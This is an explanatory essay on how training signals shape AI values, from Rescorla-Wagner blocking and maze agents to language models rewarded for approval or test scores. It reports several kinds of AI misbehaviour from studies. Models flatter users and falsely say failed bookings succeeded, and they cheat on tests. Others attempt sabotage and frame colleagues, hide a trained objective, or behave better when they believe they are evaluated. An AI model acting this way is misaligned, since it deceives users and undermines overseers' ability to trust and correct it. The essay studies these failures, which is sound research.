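Psychologists had already seen one value interfere with learning another in rats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment by Leon Kamin in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. The noise blocked learning about the light, which the rats feared little even though it now predicted the shock as reliably as the noise did.

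In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains this:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the value of one feature, and ΔV is the change in that value after a trial. λ (lambda) is the outcome, for example 1 if a reward comes and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the sum of the values of all the features present, and α is the feature's salience, which affects how quickly its value is learned. Like the temporal-difference update, the rule changes a value in proportion to a prediction error. All the features present share that error, so once some of them predict the reward fully, the error is zero and the others gain no value.

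Suppose the kitchen machine always sees smiles and well-being together and receives a reward of 1 each time. Smiles are easier to detect, so let their salience be 0.3 and that of well-being 0.1.

| After scene | Error in that scene | Value of smiles | Value of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Many | Near 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

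The final values are in the same ratio as the saliences, 3 to 1, so the machine has learned a mixture that is mostly the proxy. Further scenes of the same kind won't change the values, because they now add up to 1 and there is no error.

If the machine had learned about smiles first, so that they already had a value of 1, well-being would gain no value. Likewise, if the designers could first teach the machine to value well-being in scenes without smiles, smiles would gain no value from appearing alongside it later. But early in training the machine may not be able to detect well-being, since that takes some understanding of people. By the time it can, smiles may already have all the value. Brown and Young did not test this case, because their agents could see every colour and shape from the start.

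A concept learned late can still gain value if the older one sometimes predicts reward wrongly. Suppose one scene in fifty is like the family photograph taken during a quarrel, with smiles but no well-being and a reward of 0. That scene lowers the value of smiles by 30%. The next 49 ordinary scenes make up the loss, but a quarter of it goes to well-being, so each photograph moves 7.5% of the remaining value of smiles to well-being. After nine photographs smiles have lost half their value, and after fifty they are down from 0.75 to about 0.015. The Bayesian learner described earlier largely stopped valuing smiles after one photograph. This learner needs dozens, but it still comes to value well-being rather than smiles, even when only 2% of scenes separate the two. This may help explain why moving the coin in a small share of levels had such a large effect in CoinRun, where an agent trains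 on a very large number of levels.

The rule can also lower learned values even when every scene is good. If the machine learns in separate lessons that smiles are worth 1 and that laughter is worth 1, it will predict 2 when they occur together. When it gets only 1, it lowers both values. With equal saliences, each ends at 0.5.

Early values persist under this rule because it changes only the values of features that are present. If the grandmother's car gained value in the first months and then never appeared again, no later lesson would reduce that value.

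### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Brown and Young turned a version of this idea into a method called latent policy gradients. It leaves out the agent's 4.8 million network weights and simulates training with just ten adjustable numbers:

1. The method describes each object by its colour and shape, and adds the values of the two to get the value of the object, v.
2. It converts this value into a probability of reaching the object, e^v / (1 + e^v). At a value of 0 the agent reaches the object half the time.
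3. It simulates a training stage by adjusting the ten numbers in small steps so that the agent reaches the rewarded object more often. An extra term, controlled by a constant τ (tau), stops the value from growing beyond 1/τ.
4. If there is a second stage, it starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

The best-fitting τ was 0.698, so without a distractor the value of a trained object levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time. A table of similarities between features determines how training on one object affects the value of everything else. Starting from any set of values, a stage of training changes the value of a feature x by

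(1/τ − v) × K(x, goal) / K(goal, goal)

Here v is the value of the rewarded object before the stage, and K is the fitted similarity. The first bracket corresponds to λ − ΣV in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and the fraction corresponds to salience. The fitted similarity is 4.516 between red and itself, 8.882 between the cross and itself, and −0.414 between red and the cross. For a red cross, K(goal, goal) is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57, and K(cross, goal) is 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468. The cross therefore gets about 67% of the value (8.468/12.57), and red gets the other 33%.

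The same calculation reproduces several of the observed patterns. The values below are fractions of 1/τ. For simplicity, we assume that all values start at zero and that each stage runs until they stop changing.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
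| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Crosses end up with a value of 0.25 if they come after red diamonds, more than twice that if they come first, and 0.67 if the agent never saw a red diamond. When diamonds come first, their value hardly falls during the second stage, which contains none.

### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed choices with a loss that is 0 for perfect predictions. Guessing at random scored 0.368 and their method scored 0.151. No method that just adds up feature values could have scored better than 0.125, so theirs achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement. The loss was almost the same, at 0.153, when they held back a quarter of the training sequences, which suggests that the method was not just memorising the agents it was fitted to.

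In a harder test, the method was fitted to agents with one stage of training and then used to predict the choices of agents with two. The loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing and 0.264 for a version that considered only the last stage. Knowing what the agents had learned earlier helped a great deal in predicting what they would pursue.

The order of the stages mattered less. A version of the method that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 0.153 on the full data, nearly as good as 0.151. Brown and Young accept that order explains little of the overall variation, though it has a large effect when the two objects share a feature.

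The method's predictions identified the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of cases when they included the possibility that the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young removed that possibility and considered only the choice between the two objects, accuracy fell to 79.03%. Both figures exclude near-ties and come from the data used for fitting.

All the agents used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, an individual agent's preferences might have differed on a second run, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than the single examples. Brown and Young also mention evidence from other research that much longer training might make salience and early values less important. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which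 leaves out the way a smile's value may depend on whether it appears at a funeral or a birthday party.

### When an early value doesn't last

A value learned early is less likely to last when later training contradicts it. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first learned a rule of conduct from humans, then were trained in a second stage that rewarded only finishing the task. Some networks kept replaying their earlier experience during the second stage. In one type of network with full replay, the average probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.1% to about 12%. In networks without replay, it rose to at least 99.9%.

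The two results are compatible. After Brown and Young's agents moved on from the blue diamond, they saw no more blue objects or diamonds in that stage, so they had no chance to learn that these were worthless. The later stage in *Alignment by Socialization*, by contrast, rewarded breaking the rule. If the kitchen machine learned honesty first and then spent months in a job where small lies earned reward, its early training alone would probably not keep it honest.

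### Systems that understand their training

Maze agents have no concept of a trainer, a reward or a test, and they can't reach the program that calculates their score. These experiments therefore can't show whether a more capable system would come to value the reward signal itself.

These experiments also can't show whether a system would protect its values. The maze agent kept its preference for blue diamonds because nothing in the second stage acted on it. Byrnes was concerned about a system that avoids experiences because they would change its desires. Both systems would look the same in a chart of preferences before and after training, but designers could correct the maze agent by showing it blue diamonds without a reward. The other system might refuse to look, or behave as though the correction had worked.

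A system that understands more also has more things it could learn to value. As in Arbital's strawberry example, only a learner that can model its trainer could come to value what the trainer believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen.

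Maze agents are also easier to test. Brown and Young could put two objects in a maze and treat the agent's choice as a sign of what it valued, because the agent had no reason to choose differently when someone was watching. A system that recognised the test might instead choose the object its testers wanted it to choose.

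## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for approval or test scores?

Unlike maze agents, language models learn from text that discusses trainers, rewards and tests. Companies also train them partly on people's approval, so chatbots are the closest large-scale example of teaching a machine with a signal of people's pleasure.

### From a person's judgment to a reward

People can't judge every reply that a chatbot writes during training. As *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* explains, developers therefore train a cheaper substitute, a reward model, which may be wrong about cases unlike those it learned from. The usual procedure runs like this:

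1. The language model writes two replies to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts it until the scores predict people's choices.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable.

The scores predict choices through a formula much like the one behind Elo ratings:

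P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose 62% of people prefer a flattering reply to a candid one. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores the flattering reply about 0.5 higher than the candid one.

In the last step, developers usually subtract from each reply's score a penalty for drifting away from the original model, with a number β (beta) setting the penalty's strength. Training that runs until no further gain is possible multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores before the penalty. Suppose 62% of people prefer a flattering reply, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.5, and the original model flatters in 10% of its replies. Training raises that share to 23% with β at 0.5 and to 94% with β at 0.1, so when the penalty is weak,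 a modest majority preference can become something the model does nearly every time.

The reward model serves the same purpose as Hibbard's happiness recogniser, but it estimates whether someone would approve of a reply, which is narrower than whether they are happy. Agreement, confidence and the appearance of a finished job all tend to get approval, and any of them could become a proxy.

For programming and mathematics, developers often reward a model when its answer passes automatic tests, rather than using a human judge. A grader is anything that scores the output, such as a reward model or a set of tests.

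### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

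Changing the weights can reverse which of two options scores higher, as with the fitness assistant's midnight walks. A flattering reply can come to score higher than a candid one this way, even if no one rewards flattery on purpose.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting that approval no longer tracked benefit to users. The researchers in the tank story had the same problem with their held-back photographs.

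*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hibbard had hoped to avoid this problem by weighting the distant future heavily, but users give a thumbs-up seconds after the reply, long before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The motive is even harder to establish, because a sycophantic chatbot would produce the same flattery whether it valued people's good mood, wanted the thumbs-up, or just had a habit of agreeing.

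### When two users in a hundred reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied thumbs-up training under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users, much as *RLVER* did for its emotion scores. After each round of conversations, training made replies that had received a thumbs-up more likely and replies that had received a thumbs-down less likely.

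The users discussed a temptation such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in all four situations. For example, when the booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through. Users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they gave worse ratings when the model mentioned an error.

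In those runs, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about temptation more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the habit in the 2% and give everyone else sound advice.

A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give +1 for encouragement and −1 for candid advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone candid advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest candid advice earns 1. The difference is small, but the model loses no reward by pursuing it, because it can treat the majority exactly as before.

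The model told users apart by the character descriptions that came with each conversation. These presented susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful training conversations with another language model helped in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of making one. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

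Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these users were simulated and that some of their reactions were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give similar feedback. The pattern also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A habit of agreeing with everyone can't explain why a model encourages one user but cautions another with the same problem. The model might be choosing the response it predicts each user will approve of, or it might have learned a narrower rule, such as "encourage people who seem dependent". Testing it with a user who seems dependent but is known to dislike encouragement would distinguish these explanations, because only the narrower rule would lead the model to encourage that user.

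The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the situation. The model could have learned a distorted idea of what is good for people. But training could also have made the harmful reply likely already, with the reasoning produced to fit it. Other studies have found that written reasoning often doesn't reflect how a model reaches its answer.

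### Exploiting a bias that was never rewarded

Whether a model has learned a narrow rule or a general interest in the grader's approval should affect how it behaves in ways that have never earned reward. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that allows this comparison. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all fictitious, then trained it to exploit some of them. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and another was that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

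The trained model also exploited biases that Marks and colleagues had left out of this second stage. It can't have learned these behaviours as separate habits, because training had not rewarded them. The model had connected the rewarded behaviours with what it knew about reward models, and it acted on the rest of that knowledge.

The researchers trained the model further to hide its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. They could examine the model's training data and internal activity as well as talk to it, while the fourth team could only talk to it. *Diff Mining* later examined the same model by comparing which words it favoured before and after the extra training. The words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", the last of which pointed to what the biases had in common.

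The researchers set out to create this objective, so their model shows that a language model can have it, not that ordinary training often produces it. A more innocent explanation is also possible, because a model that reads that graders like chocolate in recipes might infer that other people like it too and add it for their sake.

### Cheating that spreads

A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for instance by interfering with how the tests report their results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked what else a model learns when such cheating is rewarded. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in extra training documents, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models.

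The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the programming tests, for example by attempting sabotage and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The framing did not change the reward, so what the model learned must have depended partly on what the cheating meant in context. Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

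The Bayesian learner from the smile example gives a rough idea of how this could work. Suppose it assigns a probability of 5% to "I break rules when it pays" and 95% to "I do as I'm told". If its instructions forbid cheating, an act of cheating might have a probability of 90% under the first description and 5% under the second. A single rewarded act of cheating then raises the probability of the first description from 5% to about 49%. If the instructions permit cheating, the act is about equally likely under both descriptions, so the probability stays at about 5%. A network doesn't store such numbers, but a similar inference might explain the effect of framing.

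In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models of different sizes, using competitive programming problems with three known loopholes. When the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most runs. When the models' only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 artificial documents, two learned to cheat and two didn't.

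The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one run that used only the documents, a small model called Olmo-7B framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that tested for this, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the other three tests. In a second run with a different random seed, it framed a colleague in 39% of trials. Two of the four models also misbehaved more after reading the documents, before they had received any reward for cheating, so reward wasn't the only cause, at least in those two. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase.

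The effect of framing was also unclear. Golechha and colleagues tried six framings on one model, and on two tests the model misbehaved most under framings meant to prevent it. They later agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this. They suspect that larger models or a greater variety of loopholes might produce a stronger effect. With only three loopholes, a model can memorise each one without learning anything general about cheating.

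Two further findings make it harder to infer a model's motives. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was stronger, some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. In a small test, telling a misbehaving model that it was being evaluated reduced the misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. A low rate of misbehaviour might therefore reflect the model's response to cues that it is being evaluated.

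### Honest answers with the wrong reasoning

Both cheating experiments wrongly rewarded programs that hadn't solved the problem. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tested whether a model can learn to cheat when every example it learns from is honest. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one incorrect test, so no honest program could pass every test. With a special instruction to pass the tests anyway, the model cheated 28% of the time.

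The researchers collected the model's answers, kept only the 146 honest ones, and checked many of them by hand. They then trained the model on these examples without the special instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training. When they kept the instruction during training, it cheated less often.

The answers were honest, but the reasoning that led to them was often about the tests. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one of the tests was wrong. Training made both the honest answers and this reasoning more likely. Similarly, the kitchen machine might consider holding a photograph of smiling people up to the camera, decide to help the family instead, and become more likely to think of the photograph next time.

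Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. One reader pointed out that training on written reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning more often, but that this doesn't show the training strengthens the hidden computation that produced an answer. The researchers agreed that training on the answers alone would be a useful comparison.

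The result also depended on how often a model cheated before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Even so, every model cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction left in. The researchers tested only one kind of task, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But they did show that a perfect record of good outcomes doesn't guarantee that training reinforces good reasons.

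### Which motivations does training select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed a general way to predict a model's motivations, called the behavioral selection model. Training keeps or discards patterns of thought depending on the behaviour they produce. The patterns that influence a model in use should therefore tend to be those that caused the actions that got them kept during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that this process would favour.

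| Motivation | What it aims at | Why training would keep it | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or having influence once the model is in use | It finds whatever earns reward | Keep looking for ways to score well, including new ones |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that could be almost anything | Earning reward helps the model get into use, where it can pursue the goal | Try to gain power |
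| A kludge | Many particular things that led to reward, such as agreeing with users | Each of them worked in training | Keep doing them, but probably not invent ambitious new strategies |

In the ideal case, all three produce the same behaviour during training, so you couldn't tell them apart even with a complete record of that behaviour. In the terms used for the kitchen machine, fitness-seeking includes valuing the signal, and a kludge is a mixture of proxies and dispositions.

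Valuing the intended concept is missing from the table because it leads to less reward whenever cheating works. For example, a model that values solving the problem gets less reward than one that exploits the tests. If the developers say that exploiting the tests is fine, a model that values doing what they ask can exploit them too, so it no longer gets less reward. This may partly explain why permission to cheat made such a difference in MacDiarmid and colleagues' results.

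The selection model fits some of the other cases less well. It explains why Williams and colleagues' language model came to treat susceptible users differently, but not whether the cause was a kludge or an interest in approval. Marks and colleagues' language model went beyond the behaviour that had earned it reward, which fits fitness-seeking better than a kludge, but the researchers had given it the beliefs it needed to do this.

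MacDiarmid and colleagues' training didn't reward sabotage, so selection by reward can't explain it directly. The explanation also has to assume that a model's traits are connected, so that strengthening one can strengthen others. A pattern can also survive training because it accompanies what gets selected. In the honest examples from the "perfect labels" experiment, thinking about the tests didn't cause the honest answers, but training strengthened that thinking because it was in the same text.

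*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges a larger omission, which is that a model might change its motivations by reflecting on them. This could be the most important influence of all. The post predicts that motivations will change while models are in use too, as the models gain memory and communicate with one another, just as culture shapes much of what people want.

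### Does the model side with the grader?

Researchers can test whether a model cares about its grader by changing what the model believes the grader likes and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the grader's preferences in a request is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on invented articles and textbooks that presented those preferences as fact.

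They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in a program and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated the grader gap:

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses style A) − (how often the second copy uses style A)

Style A is the one the first copy believes the grader rewards. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The comparison also addresses the innocent explanation of the chocolate recipes, which is that the model adds the feature the grader rewards in order to please the developers. A model can't be doing that if it believes the developers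 want the opposite.

The researchers applied this method to versions of a model saved at several points during an OpenAI training run in the o3 family. The run was meant only to improve capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late version's decision to keep or break the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. Its honesty could therefore disappear if that belief changed.

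The method passed some reasonable checks. Højmark and colleagues found an average gap of 86 points in a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A second model trained to cheat, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched its makers' view that it had learned cheating less thoroughly. The researchers also trained models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the gap always favoured the one the model had been trained to please. A reader discussing *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a longer account of the study, pointed out that the user-pleasing model's results were weaker on three other sets of tasks, where it was close to neutral between user and grader or leaned slightly towards the grader.

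In one clear example from the study, a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the request suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues add that training versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what a grader would reward, without special prompting.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so their results may overstate what users would see in a released product. Anthropic has looked for related signs in its own models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. They also quote Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes an experiment that suppressed this awareness. The model did less of what graders reward,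 but the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misbehaviour. So awareness of the grader had some influence on that model, but it doesn't seem to have been the main reason the model behaved well.

### Wanting reward and using it

A model that acts to satisfy its grader may pursue reward for its own sake or to protect another goal. For example, it might seek high scores to avoid retraining that would change its goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because both look the same while the model is being graded.

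Asking a model about its motives doesn't help much. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question about reward with long speculation about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. Its answers could be used to support nearly any account of its motives. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that behavioural tests have to change a model's beliefs about oversight, since its ordinary behaviour may depend on those beliefs. But if a model wants reward only as a means to something else, even a large grader gap won't reveal what that is.

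*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a forum essay, discusses how far ahead a reward-seeking model would look. Some models might seek reward only in the current episode, the stretch of activity that receives a single score. According to the essay, this is the most likely kind of reward-seeker, because reinforcement learning favours it directly. Others might care about reward beyond the episode and behave well in training so that training doesn't change that goal. The essay rates this kind as moderately likely, partly because developers who discard models that misbehave openly would tend to keep the ones that don't.

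## Does it help that the system already has the intended concept?

By the time a language model receives its first reward, it has learned from human text roughly what people mean by happiness, honesty and harm. Hibbard's machine would have had to build its idea of happiness from labelled faces. If a modern system already has a good concept of happiness, its designers may only need to make it care about that concept. Researchers disagree about how much easier this makes their task.

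### Understanding without caring

A system can have a concept in its world model without its value function giving that concept any weight. Suppose the kitchen machine has read thousands of novels and correctly predicts that the father would hate to lose his ambition to write. If its value function penalizes outcomes he would hate, the machine leaves his ambition alone. But if only his satisfaction score counts, the machine can use the same prediction to remove the ambition at a moment when he can't object.

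A con artist may understand a widow's hopes better than her friends do, without caring about them. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire. The orthogonality thesis, the modern version of this idea for machines, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

An existing concept could still help the designers in two ways. Training might attach value to it more easily than to a new one, or the designers might find it inside the network and attach the value themselves.

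### Loosemore's contradictory nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that a truly intelligent machine can't understand what its programmers intended and care so little about it. The nanny of the title is an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore found the story incoherent because it requires the machine to be clever enough that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose.

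Hibbard had said something similar about smiley faces, but Loosemore added an argument about error:

1. A capable machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain mistakes, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When the programmers protest that they never meant a drip, they give it strong evidence of such a mistake.
3. To go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
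4. No machine can coherently hold that doctrine while knowing how fallible it is.

He expected a machine with this flaw to notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He also thought the horror stories assumed one kind of design, in which explicit goal statements feed a logical reasoning engine. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single statement can control the system's behavior. He pointed out that nobody had built a logical machine with human-level intelligence, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation systems already existed in the form of people.

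Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), had already answered an earlier version of this argument. In his phrase, the genie knows but doesn't care. A superintelligence would understand a wish better than the person making it, but its designers have to give it a goal at the start, when neither they nor the young system understands human values well. They can't use the finished system's understanding to set that goal. Telling the young system to become friendly once it knows what friendliness is doesn't solve this, because the designers would still have to supply a criterion for what it should become.

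A reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's argument, says more precisely that a machine can be uncertain about all its beliefs without doubting its goal, because it doesn't treat the goal as something that could be mistaken. Suppose the nanny's goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a pattern extracted from training data. The programmers' protest is good evidence that they meant something else, but it gives the machine no reason to doubt that the drip will produce the pattern.

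Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant. For that machine, the protest is evidence that the plan would fail. He suggested code that checks the machine's goals against its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine might rewire the programmers so that they approve, and Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult them first would rewire them before doing so. His question is fair if consulting them is a fixed rule, but if the machine is maximising their approval, it has an obvious reason to rewire them first. So the designers still need to get the right goal into the machine, which was the original difficulty.

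His point about design has held up better. A language model is more like his swarm than his logical engine, and it does take context into account. But such a network also produced GPT-4o's flattery, so spreading values over many weak constraints doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

### Did language models refute the 2008 argument?

When Yudkowsky wrote about molecular smiley faces in 2008, no machine could answer everyday moral questions in plain language. Turner later asked a language model about the smiley-face case and reported that it answered correctly.

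In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment is easier than they once did, given how well GPT-4 follows directions and keeps within moral limits. He said that MIRI had never predicted an AI that couldn't understand human values. His claim was instead about getting a usable specification of which outcomes are good. He argued that GPT-4 provides something like one, with judgment close to an average person's, before it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

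The two sides then disagreed about what the old argument had been. Barnett's side could point to the 2008 essay, in which Yudkowsky described the real problem as one of communication: designers had to convey the boundary of a category such as "good", and no training data could fully specify it. If a network learns most of that boundary from ordinary text, communication looks easier than he expected. MIRI's defenders replied that they had spent years explaining that an AI would know what people want and not care. On their reading, the essay was about what a system would pursue after training on examples, so communication has failed if the system can describe the category but pursues something else.

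The text supports both readings. But Bensinger's argument depended partly on the understanding coming too late to be useful. GPT-4 had much of this understanding while people could still retrain it. That removes one reason for pessimism, though not the main one.

The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude if they knew much more and thought for a very long time. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect the second kind to be harder to learn. To predict or manipulate a man's behaviour, a machine needs a model of what he will think and do given what he actually believes. What he would want if he knew all the facts never influences his behaviour, so a machine that only predicts him does not need to model it.

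In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says GPT-4 may merely understand morality, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises much as a person's would. A correct answer about smiley faces doesn't show which explanation is right, because raters give high scores to correct answers, and a model that aimed only for a high score would give them too. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues are more informative because they changed what the model believed about its grader. Later versions of the model followed the grader more.

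### Alignment by default

The most hopeful argument is that training will tend to settle on the intended concept even if no one solves the problem first. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this argument in his 2020 essay "Alignment by Default".

A litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature and pressure, because the other details have little effect at that distance. If most of the world is like this, very different learners should arrive at the same summaries, called natural abstractions, because those are useful for prediction. AXRP's *15* (2022), an interview with Wentworth, covers this work on information at a distance and its relevance to AI. Tree and temperature are plausible natural abstractions. The hope is that human values are one too, so that a system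 trained to predict the world would form the concept before receiving any rewards.

Rough arithmetic shows why already having the intended concept would help. Suppose a world model contains 100,000 concepts. Picking one out takes about 17 bits of information, whether the concept is "smile" or "how people are faring". "Smile" would be far simpler for a learner starting from raw pixels, but that advantage disappears if the learner already has both concepts. With 5% of labels wrong, the odds are then 19 to 1 in favour of the intended concept after a single photograph of a quarrelling family.

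The same world model also contains people who label things. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains Wentworth's argument that the main rival to the intended concept is a detailed model of how the designers collected their data. As in the strawberry example, this model fits the labels better than the intended concept does because it also predicts the labelling mistakes. Wentworth hopes that the model is more complicated than the intended concept, and that some form of regularisation, such as added noise, will keep the learner from reaching it.

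How long that protection lasts depends on how much more complicated the rival is. Suppose modelling the labellers takes 30 bits more than modelling human values. A learner that prefers simple concepts then starts out at about a billion to one in favour of values. As with the plastic strawberries, each mistake that only the rival predicts shifts the odds by a factor of 19. Seven such mistakes bring them close to even, and the eighth puts the labellers ahead. If the learner expects 30% of labels to be wrong, each mistake counts for much less and it takes 25 of them. Noise therefore buys time, but the number of predictable mistakes in a large set of human ratings is likely to be far higher than 25. (People's liking for flattery alone would provide them.)

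Byrnes doubts that the thing we want is simpler than similar things we don't want, as he did for lying and getting caught. He also objects to relying on natural abstractions, because a machine judging whether a new technology is good has to evaluate the future in which people have adopted it, and that future may have natural abstractions of its own. If people could copy their minds, for instance, "one person" might stop being a clear category, and it would then be unclear how to apply a concept of welfare that counts persons.

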